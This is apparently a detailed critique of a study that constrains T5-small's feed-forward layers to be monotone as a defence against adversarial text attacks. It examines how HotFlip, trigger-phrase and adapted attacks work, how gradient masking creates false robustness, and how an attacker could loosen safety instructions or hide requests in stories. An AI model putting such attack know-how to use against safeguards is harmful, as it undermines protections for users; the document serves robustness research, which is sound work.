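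The pretrained model did best on CNN/DailyMail, probably because it had already trained on that dataset. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5, explains that its final models trained on a mix of web text and supervised tasks, including CNN/DailyMail, before fine-tuning. Hugging Face notes that a later version, T5 v1.1, left out the supervised tasks. The baseline kept everything it had learned from this earlier training, but the monotone model lost whatever its old feed-forward layers had learned. Some of the monotone model's lower quality may therefore come from discarding those layers rather than from the constraint.

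T5-small can also do much better than any of these three models did. When its developers fine-tuned it on CNN/DailyMail itself, it reached 41.1 on ROUGE-1 and 19.6 on ROUGE-2. The experiment does not show how much the constraint would lower the scores of a model properly trained for the task.

The losses at the end of fine-tuning show a clearer gap, 2.21 for the baseline and 2.54 for the monotone model. The loss depends on the probability that a model gives to each correct token, and its exponential is called perplexity. A perplexity of 9 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. The baseline's perplexity was $e^{2.21} \approx 9.1$ and the monotone model's was $e^{2.54} \approx 12.7$, about 39% higher. The monotone model was therefore substantially worse at predicting tokens, which the small difference in ROUGE-L does not show.

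### The HotFlip attack

Cooper and colleagues ran HotFlip on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. For each article, the attack picked the five tokens where the gradient of the loss was largest and replaced each with the token that, according to the gradient, would raise the loss most. An attack counted as successful if it raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Model | Attack success | Average relative rise in loss | Average rise in loss |
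|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 69% | 21.3% | 0.42 |
| Baseline | 63% | 16.2% | 0.35 |
| Monotone | 19% | 5.2% | 0.14 |

The gap of 44 percentage points between the baseline and the monotone model has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is much too large to come from the choice of articles.

However, this version of HotFlip seems to be weaker than the original. In their main tests, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched through many combinations of changes and recomputed the gradient after each change. They made all the changes at once from a single gradient only when they needed training examples quickly, and they describe the full search as strictly stronger. The full search could raise the monotone model's 19% considerably.

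Cooper and colleagues also do not mention requiring replacements to keep the article's meaning. If the attack changes a name or a number, the loss can rise even though the model has correctly summarized the altered article. A model that is less sensitive to such details would produce fewer of these false successes for the attack.

### The trigger phrases

The trigger attack searched for a phrase that raised the loss on 80 articles, then placed it in front of 120 others. It barely affected any of the models, raising the loss by 0.97% in the pretrained model, 0.89% in the baseline and 0.73% in the monotone model. Cooper and colleagues accept that these differences are too small to support strong conclusions.

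They suggest that a fixed phrase has limited power against models that turn one text into another. That may be true of summarization, where the model has a whole article to draw on. But Wallace and colleagues found a phrase that made GPT-2 write racist text after inputs unrelated to race, so generating text does not by itself protect a model. The attack may instead have failed because its search was weak. Wallace and colleagues used gradients to choose from the model's whole vocabulary, while Cooper and colleagues favoured punctuation, special characters and common words. If an attack fails against every model, it cannot be used to compare their robustness.

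### Two different comparisons

The experiment's best-known figure, a fall in attack success from 69% to 19%, compares the monotone model with the pretrained one. Compared with the baseline, the fall is from 63% to 19%.

| Measure | Pretrained to monotone | Baseline to monotone |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip success | 69% → 19% | 63% → 19% |
| Average relative rise in loss | 21.3% → 5.2% | 16.2% → 5.2% |
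| ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | 26.6 → 24.2 (down 9.0%) | 25.0 → 24.2 (down 3.2%) |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for only 6 of the 50 points of robustness gain, so most of the gain remains when the baseline is the reference. Fine-tuning accounts for a much larger share of the loss in quality, 1.6 of the 2.4 points of ROUGE-L. The baseline is therefore the right reference for judging the new layers, and their quality loss is smaller against it. But the robustness gain and the quality loss have to be measured against the same model. The paper's abstract sets the fall from 69% beside a statement that summarization "degrades only marginally", which fits the 3.2% loss against the baseline better than the 9% loss against the pretrained model.

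The choice of reference has a similar effect in image classification. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. In the largest group, the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the robust models were on average 12.0 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness should routinely report such gaps, because most give no undefended model for comparison.

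### Loss under attack

People who use a summarizer under attack care about both how well it performs and how much worse the attack makes it. Cooper and colleagues do not report the loss under attack, but their figures allow an estimate. The baseline's loss rose by 0.35, or 16.2%, so it must have been about $0.35 / 0.162 \approx 2.16$ before the attack and about 2.51 under attack.

| Model | Estimated loss before attack | Estimated loss under attack |
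|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.97 | 2.39 |
| Baseline | 2.16 | 2.51 |
| Monotone | 2.69 | 2.83 |

On these estimates, the attack damages the monotone model least but still leaves it with the highest loss. Even before any attack, the monotone model performs worse than the baseline does under attack.

The estimates are rough because the reported percentage is an average of the percentages for single articles. Suppose two articles have losses of 1 and 3, and the attack adds 0.3 to each. The losses rise by 30% and 10%, which average 20%, so the calculation gives a starting loss of 1.5 when the true average is 2. All three estimates could be too low for this reason. But the monotone model would have the lower loss under attack only if the baseline's estimate were too low by about 0.3 more than the monotone model's.

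Another rough check is to add each model's rise in loss under attack to its loss at the end of fine-tuning, which gives 2.56 for the baseline and 2.68 for the monotone model. The gap is smaller, and the two sets of losses probably come from different texts, but the order is the same. The monotone model therefore seems to end up no better than the attacked baseline, though only the actual losses under attack could confirm this.

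### Why a relative threshold favours a weaker model

A 10% rise in loss is about 0.22 for the baseline but 0.27 for the monotone model. To count as a success, the attack therefore has to raise the monotone model's loss by about a quarter more than the baseline's. In the extreme case, a model could ignore the article and give every token the same probability. Its loss would be very high, but no change to the article could raise it, so its attack success rate would be zero.

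*Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) warns of the same problem with scores that divide a classifier's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones. A classifier that guesses at random gets a perfect score, so the paper compares these scores only between models with similar accuracy on clean images.

Most of the HotFlip result does not depend on the threshold. The average rise in loss, a measure that uses neither a threshold nor percentage changes, was 0.14 for the monotone model and 0.35 for the baseline, a 60% reduction. The trigger-phrase result, however, depends on the measure used. Multiplying each percentage by the model's estimated starting loss gives a rise of about 0.02 for all three models, so the monotone model's small advantage disappears.

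A fairer test would attack an ordinary model that summarizes no better than the monotone one. The baseline was probably such a model partway through fine-tuning, because its loss fell from 2.94 to 2.21 and must have passed the monotone model's 2.54. If HotFlip succeeded about 63% of the time against that earlier version, the monotone model's advantage could not come from weaker summarization.

### Missing and inconsistent details

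The paper defines attack success in two ways. In its description of the method, an attack succeeds if ROUGE-L falls by more than 10%, but in its results, an attack succeeds if the loss rises by more than 10%. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to the reference summary, while ROUGE-L scores the summary the model writes. An attack can therefore raise the loss without changing a word of the output. Cooper and colleagues give no ROUGE scores under attack, so the experiment does not show how much worse the attacked summaries were.

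Cooper and colleagues say that they repeated every experiment with five random seeds, which control chance elements such as the order of the training examples. They promise averages across the five, but all the results in their tables come from seed 42. They did rerun HotFlip with two other seeds and got identical results, which they take as confirmation that the improvement is stable. However, they attacked the same trained models each time, and the attack as described involves no random choices, so identical results are to be expected. The reruns don't show whether a second monotone model, trained from a different seed, would be equally robust.

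The two models' training also differed slightly. One part of the paper gives seven epochs (passes through the training data) for both models, while a table gives six for the baseline and seven for the monotone model. The learning rate took 15% of training to reach its full value for the monotone model and 10% for the baseline. These differences are probably too small to matter much.

The paper also describes its statistical tests inconsistently, as independent in the method section and as paired in the results section. The reported p-value for the comparison with the baseline, $3.8 \times 10^{-9}$, fits an independent test on two groups of 100. A paired test with the same t-value would give about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, so the result is highly significant either way.

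The paper does not report $p$, the number of semantic coordinates, or the activation function inside the monotone layers. The original T5 uses $\max(0, z)$, which never flattens out for large positive inputs. Cooper and colleagues' explanation of why HotFlip fails assumes an activation that flattens out, so it would not apply if they kept T5's.

They also planned a transfer matrix, a table showing how well the trigger phrases found on each model work on the others, but did not include it. Transferred attacks would help rule out gradient masking, since the HotFlip test attacked each model only with changes chosen using that model's own gradients.

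The paper also doesn't test jailbreaks. T5-small would have been a poor choice for such a test because it was trained to translate, summarize and answer questions, and had no safety training for a jailbreak to bypass.

### The missing control

The monotone model differs from the baseline in more than the sign of its weights, although Cooper and colleagues write that their results isolate "monotonicity itself as a causal factor". Its feed-forward layers take only the $p$ semantic coordinates as input, and their weights started near zero instead of at T5's pretrained values. Either change could affect robustness by itself.

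The difference in capacity could be very large. An ordinary feed-forward layer in T5-small has about 2.1 million weights. If $p$ were 16 and the layer kept its 2,048 hidden units, it would have about 66,000 weights, or 3% as many. It would also respond to a replaced token only if the replacement changed at least one of those 16 numbers. Such a layer might be hard to attack because it does so little, regardless of the sign of its weights.

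The experiment needs a fourth model that allows weights of either sign in $g$, the network inside each layer, but otherwise matches the monotone model, including the matrix $A$, the activation function, the start near zero and the training schedule. If HotFlip succeeded against this model about 63% of the time, the gain would come from monotonicity. If it succeeded about 19% of the time, the gain would come mostly from the smaller or retrained layers. The control would be useful even if $A$ was the identity matrix, because the layers would still have lost their pretrained weights, although they would not be narrower.

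Research on image classifiers gives no reliable way to predict the result. Several studies have examined low-rank layers, which pass information through fewer numbers than ordinary layers do, much as $g$ receives only $p$ coordinates. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019) found that low-rank layers in which many weights were also near zero made networks significantly more robust, though less so than adversarial training did. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) raised and lowered the rank of a network's layers directly and concluded that low rank does not imply robustness.

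More recently, by contrast, Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) found in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* that an ordinary network kept 54.96% accuracy under attack, while a low-rank version of it kept only 43.39%. They traced the difference to how unevenly the compressed layers stretched their inputs, and adding a penalty on this unevenness during training made the low-rank networks more robust. If narrow layers have the same harmful effect in T5-small, the sign constraint did more for robustness than the comparison with the baseline suggests. Testing this would take one more fine-tuning run of a small model, and Cooper and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single GPU.

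## Whether fewer successful attacks mean a more robust model

A gradient-based attack can fail for two reasons. The model may be less sensitive, so that few replacements do much damage, or damaging replacements may still exist but the gradients no longer lead the attacker to them, which is called gradient masking. A defence that works only by masking tends to fail when attackers search in another way. Cooper and colleagues attribute their result to weaker gradients in the monotone layers, which could reflect either lower sensitivity or masking.

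### The argument from weaker gradients

Their analysis follows the semantic coordinates through one feed-forward layer. If the coordinates are $s$ before the layer, they are

$$T(s) = s + g(s)$$

after it. The matrix of slopes of $T$, called its Jacobian, is

$$J_T = I + J_g,$$

where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual connection. Because $g$ has non-negative weights, $J_g$ has no negative entry, and so neither does $J_T$.

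HotFlip needs the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the input tokens, which the model computes backwards from the output, one layer at a time. At each monotone layer, the gradient at the output, $\nabla_{s'}\mathcal{L}$, becomes

$$\nabla_s \mathcal{L} = \nabla_{s'}\mathcal{L} + J_g^\top \nabla_{s'}\mathcal{L}.$$

The first term passes through the residual connection unchanged. The second is $g$'s contribution, which Cooper and colleagues argue can shrink.

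Each hidden unit in a two-layer $g$ adds a term to $J_g$ proportional to the slope of the unit's activation. Cooper and colleagues assume a saturating activation, one whose slope goes to zero for large positive inputs. Under their attenuation lemma, a unit's contribution to the gradient vanishes as its input grows without limit. Under their persistence lemma, a saturated first-layer unit stays saturated when the semantic coordinates rise, because non-negative weights can only raise its input further. Strong inputs would therefore push units into the flat region and leave HotFlip with less gradient to use.

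The paper's appendix omits the promised proof of the attenuation lemma, but the lemma is easy to verify. A term multiplied by a slope near zero is near zero if the gradient from later layers stays bounded. This is true whatever the sign of the weights, so it applies equally to an ordinary network with saturated units. Only the persistence lemma depends on monotonicity, and it covers only changes that lower no semantic coordinate. Replacing a word can raise some coordinates and lower others, which may bring a saturated unit back to where its slope is not zero.

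Neither lemma applies to ReLU, the activation $\max(0, z)$, which Cooper and colleagues may have kept from T5. ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, where raising the input has the opposite effect to the one the persistence lemma describes. For example, a unit with an input of −1 has a slope of zero, but raising the input by 2 gives it a slope of 1.

Cooper and colleagues do not report gradient sizes or how many units were saturated in the trained models, so the experiment gives no evidence that the lemmas explain the fall in attack success.

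### A monotone layer that doubles a perturbation

Even when every unit in $g$ is saturated, the gradient does not vanish. $J_g$ is then zero, so $J_T$ is the identity matrix and the layer passes on gradients and small perturbations unchanged. If some units are not saturated, the layer can amplify both.

A general result confirms this. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which the matrix stretches some vector without turning it, and the spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue. If a matrix has no negative entries, its spectral radius $r$ is itself an eigenvalue. Adding the identity matrix adds 1 to every eigenvalue, so the spectral radius of $J_T$ is $1 + r$, which is at least 1. A monotone layer of this form therefore always has some direction in which it does not shrink a small perturbation.

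Take two semantic coordinates and a single hidden unit with the ReLU activation:

$$u = \max(0,\, s_1 + s_2), \qquad g(s) = (0.5u,\; 0.5u).$$

Wherever the unit is on,

$$J_T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Consider a layer that multiplies its input by the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which has eigenvalues 2 and 1. The layer doubles a perturbation of (0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.2) but leaves (0.1, −0.1) unchanged. Six such layers in a row would multiply the first perturbation by 64, ignoring attention and normalization.

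The table compares this layer with two variants. One caps $u$ at 1, which makes the activation saturate. The other changes both output weights from 0.5 to −0.5, which the monotonicity constraint forbids.

| Layer | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1.1, 1.1) | Effect on the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, ReLU | (2, 2) | (2.2, 2.2) | Doubled |
| Monotone, capped at 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.6, 1.6) | Unchanged |
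| Negative output weights, ReLU | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Removed |

Only the layer with negative weights removes the perturbation. Cooper and colleagues attribute brittleness to cancellation, but cancellation can also remove an attacker's change. The monotonicity constraint prevents both the harmful and the protective kinds of cancellation.

The lemmas also cover only the directions in $A$. If $p$ were 16, the other 496 dimensions of the hidden state would pass through the residual connection unchanged, along with their gradients. Attention in the next block could use all of these dimensions.

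Cooper and colleagues also draw intuition from a theorem about monotone systems that change over time. Under certain conditions, almost every path in such a system eventually settles at a point of rest. This gives little reason to expect robustness, because a system can settle and still be extremely sensitive to where it starts. For example, if a number $x$ changes at the rate $x - x^3$, the system is monotone, but $x$ settles at 1 if it starts at 0.01 and at −1 if it starts at −0.01.

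### Gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning that their gradients were missing or wrong, varied randomly, or vanished or exploded over a long computation. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits the original papers had set for attackers.

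One of these defences replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of on/off values, so that with ten values a brightness of 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. Brightness then affects the classifier in steps, so the gradient with respect to brightness is zero almost everywhere, although a large enough change in brightness can still change the output. An attack designed by the defence's developers left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, kept the real steps when running the classifier, and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

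Saturation can do the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists saturating activations as one way a defence can accidentally make gradients vanish. For example, the slope of the capped layer in the table at (1, 1) predicts that lowering both coordinates to zero will lower each output by 1, but the actual fall is 1.5. With output weights of 5 instead of 0.5, the slope would still predict a fall of 1 but the actual fall would be 6, so an attacker who trusted the gradient would badly underestimate the effect of this change.

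Fleshman and colleagues saw a small case of this in MalConv, an ordinary malware detector. Their attack failed on 4.6% of files, and for all of these the detector's output was so saturated that it rounded to exactly 1.0 and left no gradient. They note that an attacker could avoid this by replacing the final activation with a linear one while preparing the attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in trained classifiers for voting data, again because the models were so confident that their outputs rounded to 0 and 1. A different loss function solved the problem.

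However, weak gradients alone would not stop HotFlip, because Ebrahimi and colleagues designed it to rank replacements by their predicted rise in loss. If the predicted rises for three replacements were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, a defence that made every gradient ten times smaller would reduce them to 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, and HotFlip would still choose the first. The attack fails only if the ranking is wrong or the best replacements do little damage. The ranking can easily be wrong because it extrapolates from the slope at the original word, and the new word may be far from it.

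Masking also occurs in text classifiers, and it can mislead attacks that do not use gradients. A classifier turns its scores for the possible classes into probabilities, and dividing the scores by a number called the temperature makes these probabilities more or less extreme. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%. If an attacker lowers the first score to 1.5, the probability falls to 62%, which clearly shows that the change helped. At a temperature of 0.1, the same change lowers the probability only from 99.995% to 99.3%. The classifier makes the same decisions at both temperatures, but at the lower one the attacker can barely tell which changes help.

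In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Raina, Tan and colleagues made this change to a film-review classifier. Its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that relies on the model's probabilities, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. When the attacker corrected the temperature first, accuracy fell back to 17.8%. Some forms of adversarial training had produced the same overconfidence by accident. With one of them, accuracy under attack was 56.5% before the correction and 18.4% after it.

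### Two tests with transferred attacks

Kouzemtchenko used transferred attacks to test for masking in a malware defence called defensive distillation. This method trains a second network to copy the first network's probabilities at a high temperature, then lowers the temperature for normal use, which can leave the second network extremely confident. One distilled detector misclassified 3.4% of attacked malware, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary network. But when Kouzemtchenko took attacked apps prepared on the ordinary network and gave them to a detector distilled at a temperature of 100, it misclassified 95.3% of them.

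The network with non-negative weights in the same study resisted every attack, but the proof against additive attacks also supports its robustness. Nothing comparable supports the 19% that Cooper and colleagues report.

Fleshman and colleagues ran a similar check on non-negative image classifiers. These are a closer comparison for the monotone T5, because in both cases the attacker could change the input in any direction and the constraint covered only part of the network. They retrained the final layers with non-negative weights and gave each class its own yes-or-no output. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point on all four datasets. A moderately strong attack then often failed to make the classifiers confident in a wrong class chosen by the attacker. On CIFAR-10, it never succeeded when the required confidence was about 30% or higher.

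To test for gradient masking, the researchers prepared attacks on the original unconstrained network, before it was retrained. Only 1.042% of these fooled the non-negative version, which they took as one reason to believe that the constraint did more than hide gradients. But they concede that stronger attacks defeat the defence. The defence also gave no benefit against even a weak attack when the attacker would accept any wrong class, and it made low-confidence errors easier to cause.

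A high success rate for transferred attacks is therefore strong evidence of masking, but a low rate is only weak evidence of robustness, because two models can have different weaknesses and an attack tailored to one may miss those of the other. Raina and colleagues also found that attacks transferred from an ordinary classifier exposed only part of the illusion of robustness in an overconfident one.

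### Checks for the monotone model

Four of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend bear on the HotFlip result. The first is to try transferred attacks. Cooper and colleagues could test the monotone model on the same articles with the replacements that HotFlip found on the baseline. If those replacements succeeded much more often than the 19% success rate of attacks that used the monotone model's own gradients, masking would be the likely explanation. Athalye and colleagues point to this pattern in a version of the on/off pixel defence that also used adversarial training. That version kept 80% accuracy when its developers attacked it directly, but only 67% against attacks prepared on another model.

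A second check is to run an attack that uses no gradients. It would try many replacements, run the model on each and keep those that raise the loss most. This takes far more computation than HotFlip but doesn't depend on the slope at the original word. Gradients give an attacker extra information, so an attack without them should almost always do worse. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading.

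The success rate also depends on how many tokens the attacker can replace. HotFlip could change only five per article. An attacker who could replace every token could turn the article into a different one, so the success rate should approach 100% as the limit rises. If it levelled off far below that, the search would be failing to find attacks that exist. If it kept rising, it would be more useful to compare how many replacements each model could withstand.

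The most demanding test is an attack designed for this defence. The attacker could use a sloping activation to compute gradients against saturated units, much as Athalye and colleagues did with their ramp. They could also recompute the gradient after every replacement. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attacks to be of very limited use, because existing attacks were tuned on earlier defences.

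Researchers often skip these checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticizes the evaluation of Sabre, a published image defence, for omitting both adapted and gradient-free attacks. Correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence. Before that correction, Sabre had been more accurate against a 100-step attack than against a single-step one, which should have been a warning because extra steps ought to help the attacker.

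A defence can pass a list of checks and still not be robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds random noise inside an image classifier and shows none of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed. In one test, the noise raised accuracy under attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged the gradients over 25 noisy runs, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence.

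Recent re-evaluations of language-model defences support testing them with attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences, most with success rates above 90%, where the original papers had usually reported rates near zero. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) also treats adapted attacks as a prerequisite for credible claims of robustness.

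### The case that the gain is real

Cooper and colleagues' best reply is that they measured the actual rise in loss after each attack rather than relying on the gradient's prediction. The average rise was much smaller for the monotone model than for the baseline, so the replacements that HotFlip chose did less damage. Their claim is also weaker than those made for some of the defences that later failed, since they describe only a local weakening of gradients and offer no global guarantee. A model that is truly less sensitive will also have smaller gradients, so weaker gradients alone are not evidence of masking.

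This reply is partly convincing, especially since HotFlip would choose the same words if all the gradients shrank equally. But masking would also produce small rises in loss, because an attacker with misleading gradients chooses poor replacements. The measured rises do not show how much the replacements that HotFlip rejected would have raised the loss.

The paper does not name its activation function, which makes its explanation harder to defend. If the function saturates, the lemmas apply, but they describe a known cause of gradient masking. If it is ReLU, saturation at large inputs cannot be masking gradients, but the lemmas do not apply and the gain needs another explanation. The narrower or retrained layers could have made the model less sensitive for reasons unrelated to monotonicity.

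To help distinguish lower sensitivity from masking, researchers could replace five random tokens in each article, give the same altered articles to both models and compare the rises in loss. Random replacements don't use gradients, so masking could not explain a difference between the models. If the monotone model's loss still rose by less than half as much as the baseline's, the model would have to be less sensitive. If the two losses rose about equally, the HotFlip result would look much more like masking. Random replacements are much weaker than a real attack, so the experiment could not establish how the monotone model would fare against a determined attacker.

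## Whether text has an order that the constraint can respect

In malware detection, the constraint gives a guarantee because padding can only raise the detector's features and the attacker gains only if the score falls. A similar guarantee for text would need an order in which the attacker's changes always move the input up and do damage only by moving the output down. Some jailbreaks come close to this, such as those that wrap a dangerous request in a long story but leave the request itself unaltered. If one semantic coordinate tracked how dangerous the prompt is, and the story could only raise that coordinate, the story could not hide the request. HotFlip fits less well because it replaces words, and a replacement can do damage whether it moves the input up or down. For example, changing "minor" to "major" in an article about an injury raises the severity and still spoils a summary of the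 article.

### Words that reverse the direction of inference

Linguists call a position in a sentence upward entailing if a more general phrase can replace the phrase there without making a true sentence false. In a downward entailing position, the same is true of a more specific phrase. Words such as "not", "few" and "every" determine whether a position is upward or downward entailing.

| True sentence | What follows from it | Direction |
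|---|---|---|
| Some workers ate a French dinner | Some workers ate a dinner | Upward |
| No workers ate a dinner | No workers ate a French dinner | Downward |
| Few students passed | Few students passed with honours | Downward |
| Every person bought a ticket | Every young person bought a ticket | Downward |
| Not every young person bought a ticket | Not every person bought a ticket | Upward again |

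The direction also depends on position. "Every" is downward for the noun after it but upward for the rest of the sentence, so "Every person bought a movie ticket" implies "Every person bought a ticket". Some phrases, such as "exactly one", have no direction. "Exactly one man ran" does not imply "Exactly one man ran quickly", or vice versa.

In Cooper and colleagues' medication example, the added words make the claim stronger. But adding "severe" to "The medication has no side effects" makes the claim weaker: "The medication has no severe side effects". Safety instructions have the same problem because they often forbid something. "Do not give any detailed instructions" is less strict than "Do not give any instructions", so an attacker could loosen the rule by adding a word.

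A monotone layer can still process these sentences correctly because its inputs are semantic coordinates rather than words. But an earlier part of the network must first identify the looser instruction and assign it a lower value for caution.

Older models did this badly. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) introduced MED, a benchmark of 5,382 sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first. After training on a large general inference dataset, BERT was right on 82.7% of upward pairs but only 22.8% of downward ones, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) explains that models trained on such data tend to treat every context as upward. The data rarely contradict this pattern, since Yanaka and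 colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in the training set.

Training on 36,000 more examples, most of them downward, raised BERT's accuracy on downward pairs to 70.3% and lowered it on upward pairs to 76.0%. On upward pairs in which one reversal sits inside another, as in "not every", accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7%. BERT seems to have changed its default direction instead of learning to track reversals. It also gave the same answers when the researchers replaced "few" with "a few", which is upward. Much stronger models exist now, but T5-small dates from the same year as these results.

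People find these judgements hard too. Yanaka and colleagues showed each of 15,339 candidate pairs to three workers, and all three gave the logically correct answer for only 21.9% of the pairs. Some of the sentences were unnatural, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Even so, people who write ordered prompt pairs to train the probes behind $A$, the matrix of chosen directions, will probably put some pairs in the wrong order.

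Languages seem to favour monotone meanings. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) discusses a proposed universal that all simple determiners, such as "every" and "some", are monotone. In an experiment it describes, a model learned both the upward "at least 4" and the downward "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which has no single direction. This supports a bias towards a consistent direction, whereas non-negative weights allow only the upward one.

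### New evidence that overturns a conclusion

In classical logic, an extra premise can never remove a conclusion. But everyday reasoning is often defeasible, meaning that new information can rightly overturn a conclusion. *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities* works through the standard example. Tweety is a bird, and birds typically fly, so we conclude that Tweety probably flies. We withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

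No monotone function of "bird" and "penguin" can reproduce this. Let $f$ be 1 if Tweety flies and 0 if not. We need

$$f(1, 0) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad f(1, 1) = 0,$$

but the second input is higher than the first and its output is lower. The function becomes monotone if the inputs are "bird" and "not a penguin", as with the allergy in the Boolean circuit. The second input then has to start high for every bird and fall when the word "penguin" appears. Ostriches and birds with broken wings need the same treatment, and nobody could list every exception in advance.

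Cooper and colleagues say that supporting evidence should not weaken a conclusion, which is true almost by definition. But whether a sentence counts as support depends on the conclusion and on the rest of the text. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), a group of people sitting around a rectangular table are probably having a work meeting, but a sentence saying that they are toddlers makes this much less likely. The same sentence would make it more likely that they are at a nursery, so it has no fixed place in a single order.

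### Ordering only some quantities

Cooper and colleagues can reply that attention introduces the reversals and that only the directions in $A$ need an order. On this view, attention lowers the value for "flies" after linking "Tweety" to "penguin", and the monotone layers then preserve the result. A designer could also leave out concepts like "bird" and order only quantities with a clear direction.

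There is some evidence that ordering a single quantity is practical. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) added an output layer to language models that chooses among eight quantity words ranked from "none" to "all". The layer estimates a proportion from the hidden state, such as 0.75 for "15 of 20 students passed", and picks the word whose typical proportion is nearest. A higher estimate can never produce a lower-ranked word. Across six models, accuracy was between 0.1 points lower and 1.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

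This is weaker support for Cooper and colleagues than it first seems. Zhang and Alanwar keep an ordinary classifier beside the monotone branch and describe that classifier as well suited to such questions, so the accuracy figures may not show what the monotone branch can do alone. The guarantee also applies only after the model has estimated the proportion. The network that produces the estimate is unconstrained, so an attacker can still lower the estimate by rewording the sentence. Proportions are an easy case too, because the training data contain the true number, and no such number exists for severity or caution.

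### Where models reverse meanings

The studies of negation in the earlier section on monotone feed-forward layers support the idea that attention introduces many reversals, but they also show that it does so unreliably. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models, whose accuracy was between 91.8% and 96.5% on plain prompts but only between 45.2% and 57.6% on negated ones. Blocking some of the later attention layers raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six. If attention promotes the wrong answer, a monotone layer after it cannot use "not" to lower that answer. Zhou and colleagues tested only explicit negation, not words such as "seldom", "nobody" or "unhappy", so their results may not extend to the other reversals in this section.

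Feed-forward layers also lower the probability of some tokens. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined units that respond to particular tokens and found that over 80% of them wrote an update pointing away from the token that had triggered them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium. Units that raised the probability of a group of related tokens became more common after about the middle of the network, but the final layers shifted suddenly towards units that lowered such probabilities. Models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

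Lowering a feature is not the same as reversing an order. Suppose a layer halves a coordinate, so that its full output is

$$T(s) = s - 0.5s = 0.5s.$$

A higher input still gives a higher output, so $T$ is monotone. But the layer's own contribution, $g(s) = -0.5s$, is not, and Cooper and colleagues' construction does not allow it. Some of the suppression found in real models may therefore preserve the order even though their layer could not produce it. Other units lower one feature because a different feature went up, which breaks the order if both features are in $A$.

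### The study of negative instructions

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, January 2026) compared attention with feed-forward layers directly. The study gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word, such as completing "The capital of France is" without saying "Paris". The more likely the model was to give the word without the instruction, the more often it broke the rule. It used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when that likelihood was below 20%, and in 44% when the likelihood was 80% or more.

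Rana then calculated how much each layer raised or lowered the forbidden word's score, which the model converts into a probability. The table shows the last layer's contributions for the prompts where the word was initially most likely.

| Component | Model obeyed | Model used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Feed-forward layer | +9.7 | +12.4 |

Attention pushed against the forbidden word, while the feed-forward layer pushed towards it whether or not the model followed the instruction. This fits the reply that reversals enter through attention. It fits less well with the idea that feed-forward layers cause trouble mainly by cancelling what attention established, since here they mostly reinforced the expected answer.

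But most of the difference between obeying and disobeying appeared in the feed-forward layer, where the gap was 2.8, compared with 0.4 for attention. The feed-forward layer may only have been amplifying a difference that attention had created earlier. To test which parts of the network produced the instruction's effect, Rana swapped values from a run without the instruction into a run with it. Swapping the whole hidden state after the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed. That swap restores the uninstructed answer, so 0.38 is the instruction's entire effect on those prompts. Swapping one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single attention layer produced most of the effect, although several together might have. Rana did not swap the feed-forward outputs separately.

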